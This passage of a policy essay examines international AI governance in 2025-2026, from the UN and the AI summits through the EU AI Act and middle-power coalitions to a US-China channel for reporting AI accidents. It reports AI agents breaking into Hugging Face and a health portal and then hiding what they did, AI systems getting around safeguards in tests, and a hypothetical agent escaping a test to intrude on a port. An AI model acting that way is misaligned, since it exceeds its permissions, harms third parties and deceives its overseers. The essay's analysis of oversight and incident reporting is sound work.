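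China has supported the UN process throughout. The Russian outlet CNews reported that at the Security Council in September 2026, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the United States rejected global governance. Beijing gives up little by taking this position in bodies that cannot bind its developers and do not discuss its military.

### The summits from Seoul to New Delhi

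Smaller meetings went further on safety, at least at first. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks become severe. The United States signed, but China did not, although it took part in the ministers' meeting.

The most specific promises in Seoul came from 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of Beijing. Each agreed to publish how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model it could not keep below that level. American and Chinese developers thus accepted the same restraint on paper, which their governments had not done. But each company set its own thresholds and could change them, and no government agreed to check compliance.

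The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

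The number of signatories rose from 28 countries at Bletchley Park to more than 80 in New Delhi as the summits' commitments became weaker. This roughly matches the prediction of Stone and colleagues' model that when a leader weakens, the group grows larger and each member contributes less. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

### The network of safety institutes

After Bletchley, several governments created institutes to test advanced AI. An international network of these institutes and equivalent offices first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. They exchange methods and run joint exercises, in which several institutes test the same model and compare their results. These exercises matter because governments that measure danger differently would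 struggle to agree on a limit, and small differences in the set-up, such as the language of the questions or the number of attempts allowed, can change a model's score. The network cannot require a company to submit a model.

China does not belong to the network. It had no single government institute when the network began, and several Chinese institutions formed a loose counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in early 2025. Distrust would probably have kept China out anyway, since a rival could learn from a good test for dangerous hacking skills what to look for in its own models. The only Chinese models that members can test are therefore those with public weights, and members may never hear of an accident inside a Chinese laboratory.

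The network depends on officials and scientists who know each other, and Kahler includes such links between government agencies among the possible foundations of a new international order. He also warns that leaders who rely on a small circle of loyalists bypass the expert bureaucracies that maintain these links. The American order of June 2026 on access to new models gives some support to this concern, because it put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave only a consultative role to the standards agency that houses CAISI, the American member of the network. However, CAISI has its own testing agreements with five leading developers, and its joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with Britain's institute shows that the cooperation still works.

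Other members can strengthen the network without the United States. In November 2026, Britain and Norway agreed to share testing methods and knowledge of advanced AI's risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Funding is a harder problem. Britain promised its institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

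### What the European Union can require

The EU is the only participant in these efforts that can punish a foreign developer. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Chinese standards. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

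These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

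Most leading American developers signed a voluntary code on how to meet their legal duties. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Chatham House rightly describes the code as contested, non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure, but a company that rejects it must still obey the law and demonstrate compliance by other means.

Some of the precautions a developer takes to comply with the law can also have effects outside Europe. A company trains a large model once and sells it in many countries, so if it secures the weights or tests whether the model can help people make weapons before the European launch, people outside Europe benefit too. It can apply other safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, only to European customers. It can also launch the model elsewhere before releasing it in Europe.

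Chinese developers are harder for the EU to regulate, because many publish their models' weights and earn little in Europe. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights from other sites. The Commission would face the same difficulty if it ordered the withdrawal of an open model. The AI Act also excludes military systems, and it gives the EU little power over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories in California or Hangzhou.

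The EU has softened other parts of the law. In 2026 it postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, partly to help European companies compete. It kept the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but the Commission has had them for only a few months. Deciding whether to fine a large American company would test its willingness to use them.

### Middle powers as a coalition

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited AI systems that had recently got around safeguards in tests. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five weeks later, leaders from 31 countries met online and left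 their experts to study how such a mechanism might work, *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* (Cotidianul) reports.

Britain did not sign the original statement, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised at the UN to lead work on a global AI agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to bring these countries together, because it will chair the G20 in 2027.

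A second group formed around France in November. Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in a declaration that promises early warning of serious cyber incidents and failures of control. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes a Canadian law professor who approves of the text but expects little from it without regulators to follow up. The companies' participation is still useful because they would usually be the first to know about an accident. A middle power could learn from them about an accident in the United States even if the US government did not disclose it.

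Middle powers have leverage that they have barely used for safety, including Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips. Britain, Canada, France and India train many leading researchers, although researchers can move and American companies pay well. The broadest leverage is access to markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU to admit only models that have passed pre-release tests and independent audits. These governments would also share testing facilities, set up a common incident-reporting system and agree on red lines before the Geneva summit.

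An example with invented numbers shows why the EU and the other middle powers would have to act together. Suppose a developer earns a profit of 100 a year, including 20 from the EU and 25 from the other middle powers, and that meeting their safety rules would cost it 30. If the EU acts alone, the developer will leave the EU market, because it loses only 20 by doing so. If they all act, leaving would lose it 45, so it complies. But the coalition fails if members that together provide more than 15 of the profit drop out, because the remaining markets are then worth less to the developer than the rules cost. Each member would be tempted to drop out, since it could get the newest model immediately while the others kept up the pressure.

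Dependence on the United States strengthens the temptation. When the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, many members of the American-led Pax Silica wanted assurances of continued access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments that fear losing access to these models cannot easily threaten to refuse them. Many of the same governments also rely on American troops or weapons for their defence.

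The hardware is no easier to use as leverage. Washington can restrict sales of ASML's machines because they contain American parts, and the Dutch government has used its own export controls mainly to keep advanced equipment from China, as Washington wanted. South Korean memory makers need American permission to equip their factories in China. If the Netherlands or South Korea withheld supplies from American customers over AI safety, it would first damage its own leading companies. By Barrett's reasoning about the ozone treaty, a trade threat works only if others believe it will be carried out.

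Middle powers also want different things. Canada is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, its own AI developer, and Gulf states want American chips for their data centres. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all backed the Finnish–Norwegian call. In November they also signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, described in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). The two commitments are compatible, but a government forced to choose would probably keep the American one, which comes with chips and proposed working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy".

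The United States and China have both shown that they will retaliate against European decisions they oppose. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the company's chips, carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks. That December the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country because of his role in European rules for social media. Neither dispute concerned AI safety, but officials will remember both when they draft AI safety rules.

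Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that middle powers acting together can preserve some technological choice. The claim is plausible and fairly modest. A country with several suppliers can avoid the least safe one, but it has no say over what any of them builds.

### One regime or many

All these efforts overlap. Bengio, for example, chairs both the UN panel and the separate international report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Klein and Patrick (2024) predicted such overlap in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that no single body could do all four tasks that AI requires: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. They expected a regime complex instead, the kind of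 loose arrangement that Keohane and Victor had described for climate change.

Klein and Patrick saw three advantages in this. Different bodies can work on different problems at the same time. Membership can vary, so that all countries discuss access to AI while a few capable ones handle a technical danger. And governments can begin with non-binding promises instead of waiting years for a treaty. Events since then have mostly supported their view. The UN has concentrated on access and evidence, the institutes on testing and the EU on law.

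Klein and Patrick concede the main objection, that a dissatisfied country can turn to another forum or create a new one. The strongest states can do this most easily, so they can favour whichever forum imposes the fewest obligations. The United States voted against the UN panel, signed the undemanding New Delhi declaration and built Pax Silica around its own supply chains. China praises the UN and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which places no limits on Chinese developers. Klein and Patrick recommend negotiating shared principles early and including rivals in at least some forums, but shared principles help little if they are vague enough for everyone to sign.

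Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more optimistic about governance spread across many bodies. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found similar priorities, including accountability, data protection and security, though the bodies pursue them differently. On transparency, for example, APEC stresses human authorisation of decisions, while the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects them. Turbov thinks this agreement will last because it arose from shared problems rather than one negotiation, and because other forums can continue if politics blocks one.

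His argument works well for rules on public services, health or consumer protection, where each country gains from its own good practice, but less well for the most dangerous models. Nine bodies can agree that security matters without limiting what a developer may release, and a single gap may be enough for a disaster. Even for ordinary rules, the documents show what officials wrote, not whether anyone complied.

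Forum shopping is also harder when rules are tied to a market. A government can ignore a UN report or skip a summit with few consequences, but a company that wants European customers must follow European law, whichever forum it prefers. Market-based rules are therefore the best protection that countries other than the United States and China have against a race to the weakest standard.

### How far these efforts can go alone

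Other countries already exchange information without joint American and Chinese leadership. The UN panel gathers public evidence, the institutes compare tests, and the French-led declaration could add warnings from companies. The large gap is information about China's private models and any accidents it does not disclose, which only Beijing can provide.

They can also achieve some parallel restraint, because the EU and any country that copies it can make testing a condition of sale. Such a requirement affects American developers more than Chinese ones, and products more than models used only within a laboratory or an army.

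Middle powers can make commitments to one another, such as refusing untested models or reporting incidents within a day. But most of them have no frontier developer to restrain, so they would be making these commitments mainly as customers. Only a few governments can make the commitment that would matter most, which is not to build or release a dangerous system.

The United Nations, the European Union and middle powers cannot create a verified regime for advanced AI on their own. Inspectors would need access to data centres and models that are mostly in the United States and China, and no other group of states can compel either country to open them. They could still prepare for an agreement between the two countries by training inspectors, testing methods of counting chips in their own data centres and drafting common definitions. Chatham House expects that serious AI governance may come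 only after a crisis, and governments would then have little time to do this work from the beginning.

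## The Trump–Xi summits and the AI incident channel, 2025–2026

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI laboratory accidents, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Busan, Beijing and Washington within a year. No group of middle powers can make China disclose an accident in one of its laboratories. The Chinese and US governments have published almost nothing about how the channel would work. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and planned another meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

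### From Busan to Beijing

The meeting in Busan on 30 October 2025 was mainly about trade. The White House summary listed Chinese promises to lift export controls on rare earths, halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl and end retaliation against American chip makers. China's account mentioned AI only in a list of possible areas of cooperation. The United States suspended for one year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

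American chip policy had already changed direction that year. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls. The administration reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could also buy the much stronger H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. These reversals gave Beijing good reason to think chip controls were negotiable.

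Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" on AI to practical cooperation. The results were mostly procedural. On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The technology site The Next Web found no schedule, working group or signed text. There was talk of "standard guardrails", but neither government had said publicly what these would cover.

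The presidents also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, these boards leave aside the hardest questions, including AI, advanced chips and export controls. Keeping these issues separate means that a dispute over farm exports need not interrupt talks on AI, but it also prevents either board from trading a concession on chips for one on AI safety.

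Both governments had reasons to talk. Both worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of the summit, adds that China fears American companies might build very capable hacking tools and deny them to China, which would leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Beijing would then benefit from rules on misuse and crisis communication even if it remained behind the United States. The same contributor expects China to keep promoting AI agents as a chance to overtake the United States, so this fear probably won't lead it to slow down.

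### The accidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. They then tried to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. An incident channel is meant for this kind of accident, in which an AI agent from one country's company compromises the security of another country's public system.

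The laboratories' chief executives took the matter to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg (2026) describes their requests in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify one another's promises, followed by a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that his company had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again.

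Altman's promise weakens the argument that competition leaves developers no choice. But both companies have a commercial interest in the rules they favour. As Roytburg observes, rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. The industry was also divided. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not think the industry as a whole needed to slow down, though his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay in November warning that people might lose control of superintelligence.

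Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that when his company was attacked, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead. His account makes it harder to treat open Chinese models simply as a danger, but it does not show that they are safe, since a model that helps defenders without restrictions may also help attackers.

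In September, Xiao, of Tsinghua University, saw the beginnings of a similar consensus in China. She pointed to the head of DeepSeek and a founder of Zhipu AI. Both had spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and stressed safety testing and responsible release.

The presidents had agreed to talks in May, before the summer's accidents, but the accidents probably affected what the officials discussed. In May most of the public discussion was about criminals and terrorists, and by September it also covered AI systems that attacked without being told to. Before the September summit, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides had discussed a formal way of communicating about uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

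### Two versions of the September agreement

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in the days before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, evidently not counting the Geneva meeting of 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

In public, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). That same day, standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

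The two governments published their accounts of the summit separately. The White House issued a fact sheet late on 25 September, whose wording appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's version is the seventh item in a list of eight outcomes, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). They compare as follows:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
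| **Name of the talks** | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US Artificial Intelligence Dialogue |
| **Status of the talks** | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| **Next round** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | Agreement to set up a bilateral channel | Agreement to set up a channel |
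| **Name of the technology** | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | No agreement on a name |

The two texts agree on everything of substance, which is better evidence than either text alone because each government wrote for its own public and could have left out what it disliked. Both texts refer to a "next" round, so both governments apparently counted the New York meeting as the first.

Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because, he says, "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In November he said that Xi liked his term, but the Chinese account of their meeting still used "artificial intelligence". If officials took "super intelligence" in its research sense, no accident in 2026 would qualify for a channel on "SI incidents", because nobody has built a superintelligence. The two governments clearly mean something broader, and the confusion will do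 little harm if they define an incident by what happened rather than by the kind of system involved.

Some work on vocabulary already exists. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy reports in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) that its unofficial dialogue with Brookings had met 14 times, and that each side had published three studies of AI terms. The two governments could use these studies when they decide what counts as an accident, an attack or a loss of control.

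Neither text names the officials who would run the channel or the events that would require its use. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Trump meanwhile ruled out wider cooperation. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States would not slow down and that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because America was at least a year ahead. Most independent estimates put the lead closer to half a year. A president who overestimates his country's lead will see less need for mutual restraint and may also overestimate what the country would lose by sharing safety research.

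### Shenzhen and the missing November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which quotes him directly. Such comparisons would go beyond the exchange of views promised in September. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

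It is unclear whether a separate round then took place. The Korea Times had reported that the American deadline apparently referred to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but neither Trump's remarks nor the Chinese accounts of the summit mention a separate session. If the presidents' conversation was the November round, it could not replace a meeting of specialists able to compare tests.

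Reports that the presidents agreed on rules for AI need similar caution. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) presents such an agreement as a result of the summit. The phrase probably comes from an interview Trump gave NBC that day, in which he said that both leaders thought it would be good to have some minimum limits. Asked what the minimum was, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day he told reporters, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no details of their content or timing.

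The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi told the press that evening that the presidents had given new guidance on the relationship, but did not mention an AI agreement with the United States in his opening statement, printed in HK01's *APEC·片|王毅總結記者會足本重溫 談中俄美歷史性會晤、六大成果* (2026).

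The evidence shows at most that Trump intends to negotiate guardrails and that Xi favours closer coordination. Even this is a change for Trump, who in September wanted to leave AI alone. He may have had domestic reasons. KJZZ links the announcement to growing technical outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

### An unwritten understanding on military AI

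In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement issued after the talks includes this understanding, as a later VOA report points out.

Without a text, its scope depends on which of Bessent's statements one uses. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the others might not if neither army regarded a single drone strike as major. An automatic missile defence system would also violate the first version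 unless the officer who switches it on counts as involved.

The understanding would be broader than the November 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it is much weaker evidence of what China accepts, because only an American minister has described the promise in detail, whereas both governments endorsed the wording in 2024. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with the promise, but he has said similar things about civilian AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

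Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that vague wording would be a problem in practice. The Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an opponent does. Unless they define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may simply approve what the machine recommends. Liao also thinks researchers have produced too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officers from both countries could work on such scenarios together without revealing how their own systems operate.

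### One accident, step by step

A hypothetical accident illustrates what the channel would require. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a company in California and gets into the computers of a Chinese port, halting cargo for nine hours. The port's engineers can tell that the intrusion came from the United States, but not whether anyone ordered it.

The American company has to notice that its agent is missing, and the victim may know about the damage first. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. A four-day delay would be dangerous if Chinese officials spent it looking for an American military unit.

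Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. The company in the example has reasons to delay, since it may face lawsuits and would have to admit breaking into a foreign network. Existing rules were not written for this purpose. California's 2025 frontier AI law normally gives developers 15 days to report covered incidents, which is far too slow for a crisis. An international channel therefore depends on domestic regulation, which Trump has mostly opposed.

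Officials in Washington must then decide whether the accident is serious enough to report. Triolo suggests a low threshold that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would meet. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

The port accident would probably meet both tests, but at different times. Under Triolo's test, Washington should send a warning as soon as it learns of the intrusion, perhaps before the cargo stops. Under Chan's, it could wait until the harm was clear. Early warnings are more useful, but Triolo's test would also require more of them. If agents crossed the border 100 times a year and caused serious harm three times, 97 of the 100 reports would concern minor events. The two sides could send these in a routine monthly list and keep the urgent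 line for intrusions that were still in progress or affected essential services.

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who might work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In the example, these staff would tell Beijing when the agent escaped, which systems it had reached, whether it was still active and how to stop it. They would also have to say that nobody had ordered the attack, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe them.

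Suppose that Chinese officials initially see a 30 percent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They expect Washington to report 90 percent of real accidents, but also to pass off 20 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. If a message arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9 percent

If no message arrives, it rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77 percent

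With a reliable channel, silence caused by a company's late report or an official's hesitation could thus convince Beijing that it was under attack. Without a channel, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack would have stayed at 30 percent. If Beijing believed that Washington would describe every attack as an accident, a message would achieve nothing, leaving the estimate at about 32 percent. The sender therefore needs to offer some evidence, such as records of the agent's activity.

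Beijing's reply should at least confirm that it has received the warning and say whether the agent is still active in the port. It might also promise not to retaliate while engineers investigate. The technical staff could handle the first two points, but the third would need a political decision. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that if an accident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should hear about it quickly. The channel would then need a way to escalate beyond the technical staff, through people at each end who could reach a president at night.

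The records that prove an accident also reveal what the agent can do and which software flaw it used. American intelligence agencies may want to keep that flaw for themselves, while the Chinese reply would show which of the port's defences had failed. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control, though it is smaller here because each report exposes only one incident. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree to use reports only for dealing with the accident, but neither could fully check that the other complied.

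Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an attack, the government sending the message may have little to admit. If a criminal group used a Chinese open model against American hospitals, Washington would want Beijing's help with an investigation more than an explanation. The 2015 cyber agreement already gave officials a procedure for such requests. Using one channel for both kinds of incident would require fewer staff, but accusations about attacks could make each government slower to admit its own accidents.

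### Chips, the trade truce and two presidents

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips rented abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The summit went ahead anyway, and Xi called for coordination on AI safety.

This was a better result than in Geneva in 2024, where the dispute over chips dominated the talks. But it was not a severe test, because China was hosting leaders from around the Pacific that week and had good reason to avoid a public quarrel. China could still retaliate later, and that could directly affect the AI talks. Bessent manages those talks for the United States and also favours tight chip controls, so his Chinese counterparts can hardly treat the two subjects as unrelated. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department issued the new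 rule, has been more willing to sell chips to China.

Trump's position on chips leaves room for further changes. After Shenzhen he said that China should get only "older chips". He also said that he would accept a complete halt to sales, but that China would then make its own. Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. If Chinese companies no longer want the chips Washington is prepared to sell, offering more of them will not persuade Beijing to accept limits on AI. The new restrictions on rented computing power may matter more to China, but Washington would find it politically harder to lift them.

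The trade truce agreed in Busan is another weak point. It was due to end in November 2026, and in September the presidents extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. If it lapses, the two governments could return to tariffs and rare-earth restrictions before they agree on how to run the AI channel. They have kept trade talks going, though, and in Shenzhen both sides agreed to maintain the truce until January, according to BigGo Finance.

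American politics could help or hinder cooperation with China. The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections of November 2026, but Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that this had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. The election may have changed the politics of AI more. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development. A Congress more worried about AI might finally require companies to report incidents, which the channel needs, but it might also be less willing to let Trump offer China concessions on chips.

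For now the talks depend heavily on the two presidents. Xi went to the airport in Shenzhen to meet Trump, an honour he had not previously given a visiting foreign leader, and Trump has praised him warmly. This rapport makes it easier to begin an agreement that officials would have argued over for months. It also lets Trump announce joint guardrails that no one has written down, and a personal falling-out could end the effort just as quickly. Earlier crisis lines failed partly because either government could stop answering them as a political protest. Nothing the two governments have published about the AI channel would prevent this.

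### As far as the relationship can go?

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still sees some value in the talks, which could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

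Other analysts are more optimistic about starting small. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), in The News International, cites analysts who thought the AI channel would matter more in the long run than the extended truce. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wants the two sides to start by discussing how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later ones. Xiao goes furthest, calling continued dialogue a strategic necessity that can manage common dangers and build technical confidence even while the rivalry continues. She has a professional stake in dialogue because she works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, but she also warns that the governments must move quickly and set clear goals.

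These views differ mainly over whether a working channel would make the next agreement easier. It could, because regular reports would give both governments a shared record of accidents. A government that has seen several serious accidents may fear a catastrophe more and trust its rival's warnings more, and in the race models both changes favour restraint. Precedents from the past decade are less encouraging. The 2015 cyber agreement also had a hotline, but its regular meetings soon lapsed, and the 2024 nuclear statement did not lead to another agreement while Biden was in office.

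McGuire has the stronger case on limits to what either country may build. Since September the two presidents have added spoken promises on guardrails and military AI, but the United States has tightened its chip controls and neither government has accepted a restriction on its developers. He may be too pessimistic about warnings of accidents. The two governments could still name the offices that would send and receive warnings, agree on what would trigger one and send a test message, all without giving up a model or a chip. Trump and Xi could order this work in Miami, a few weeks before the trade truce runs out.
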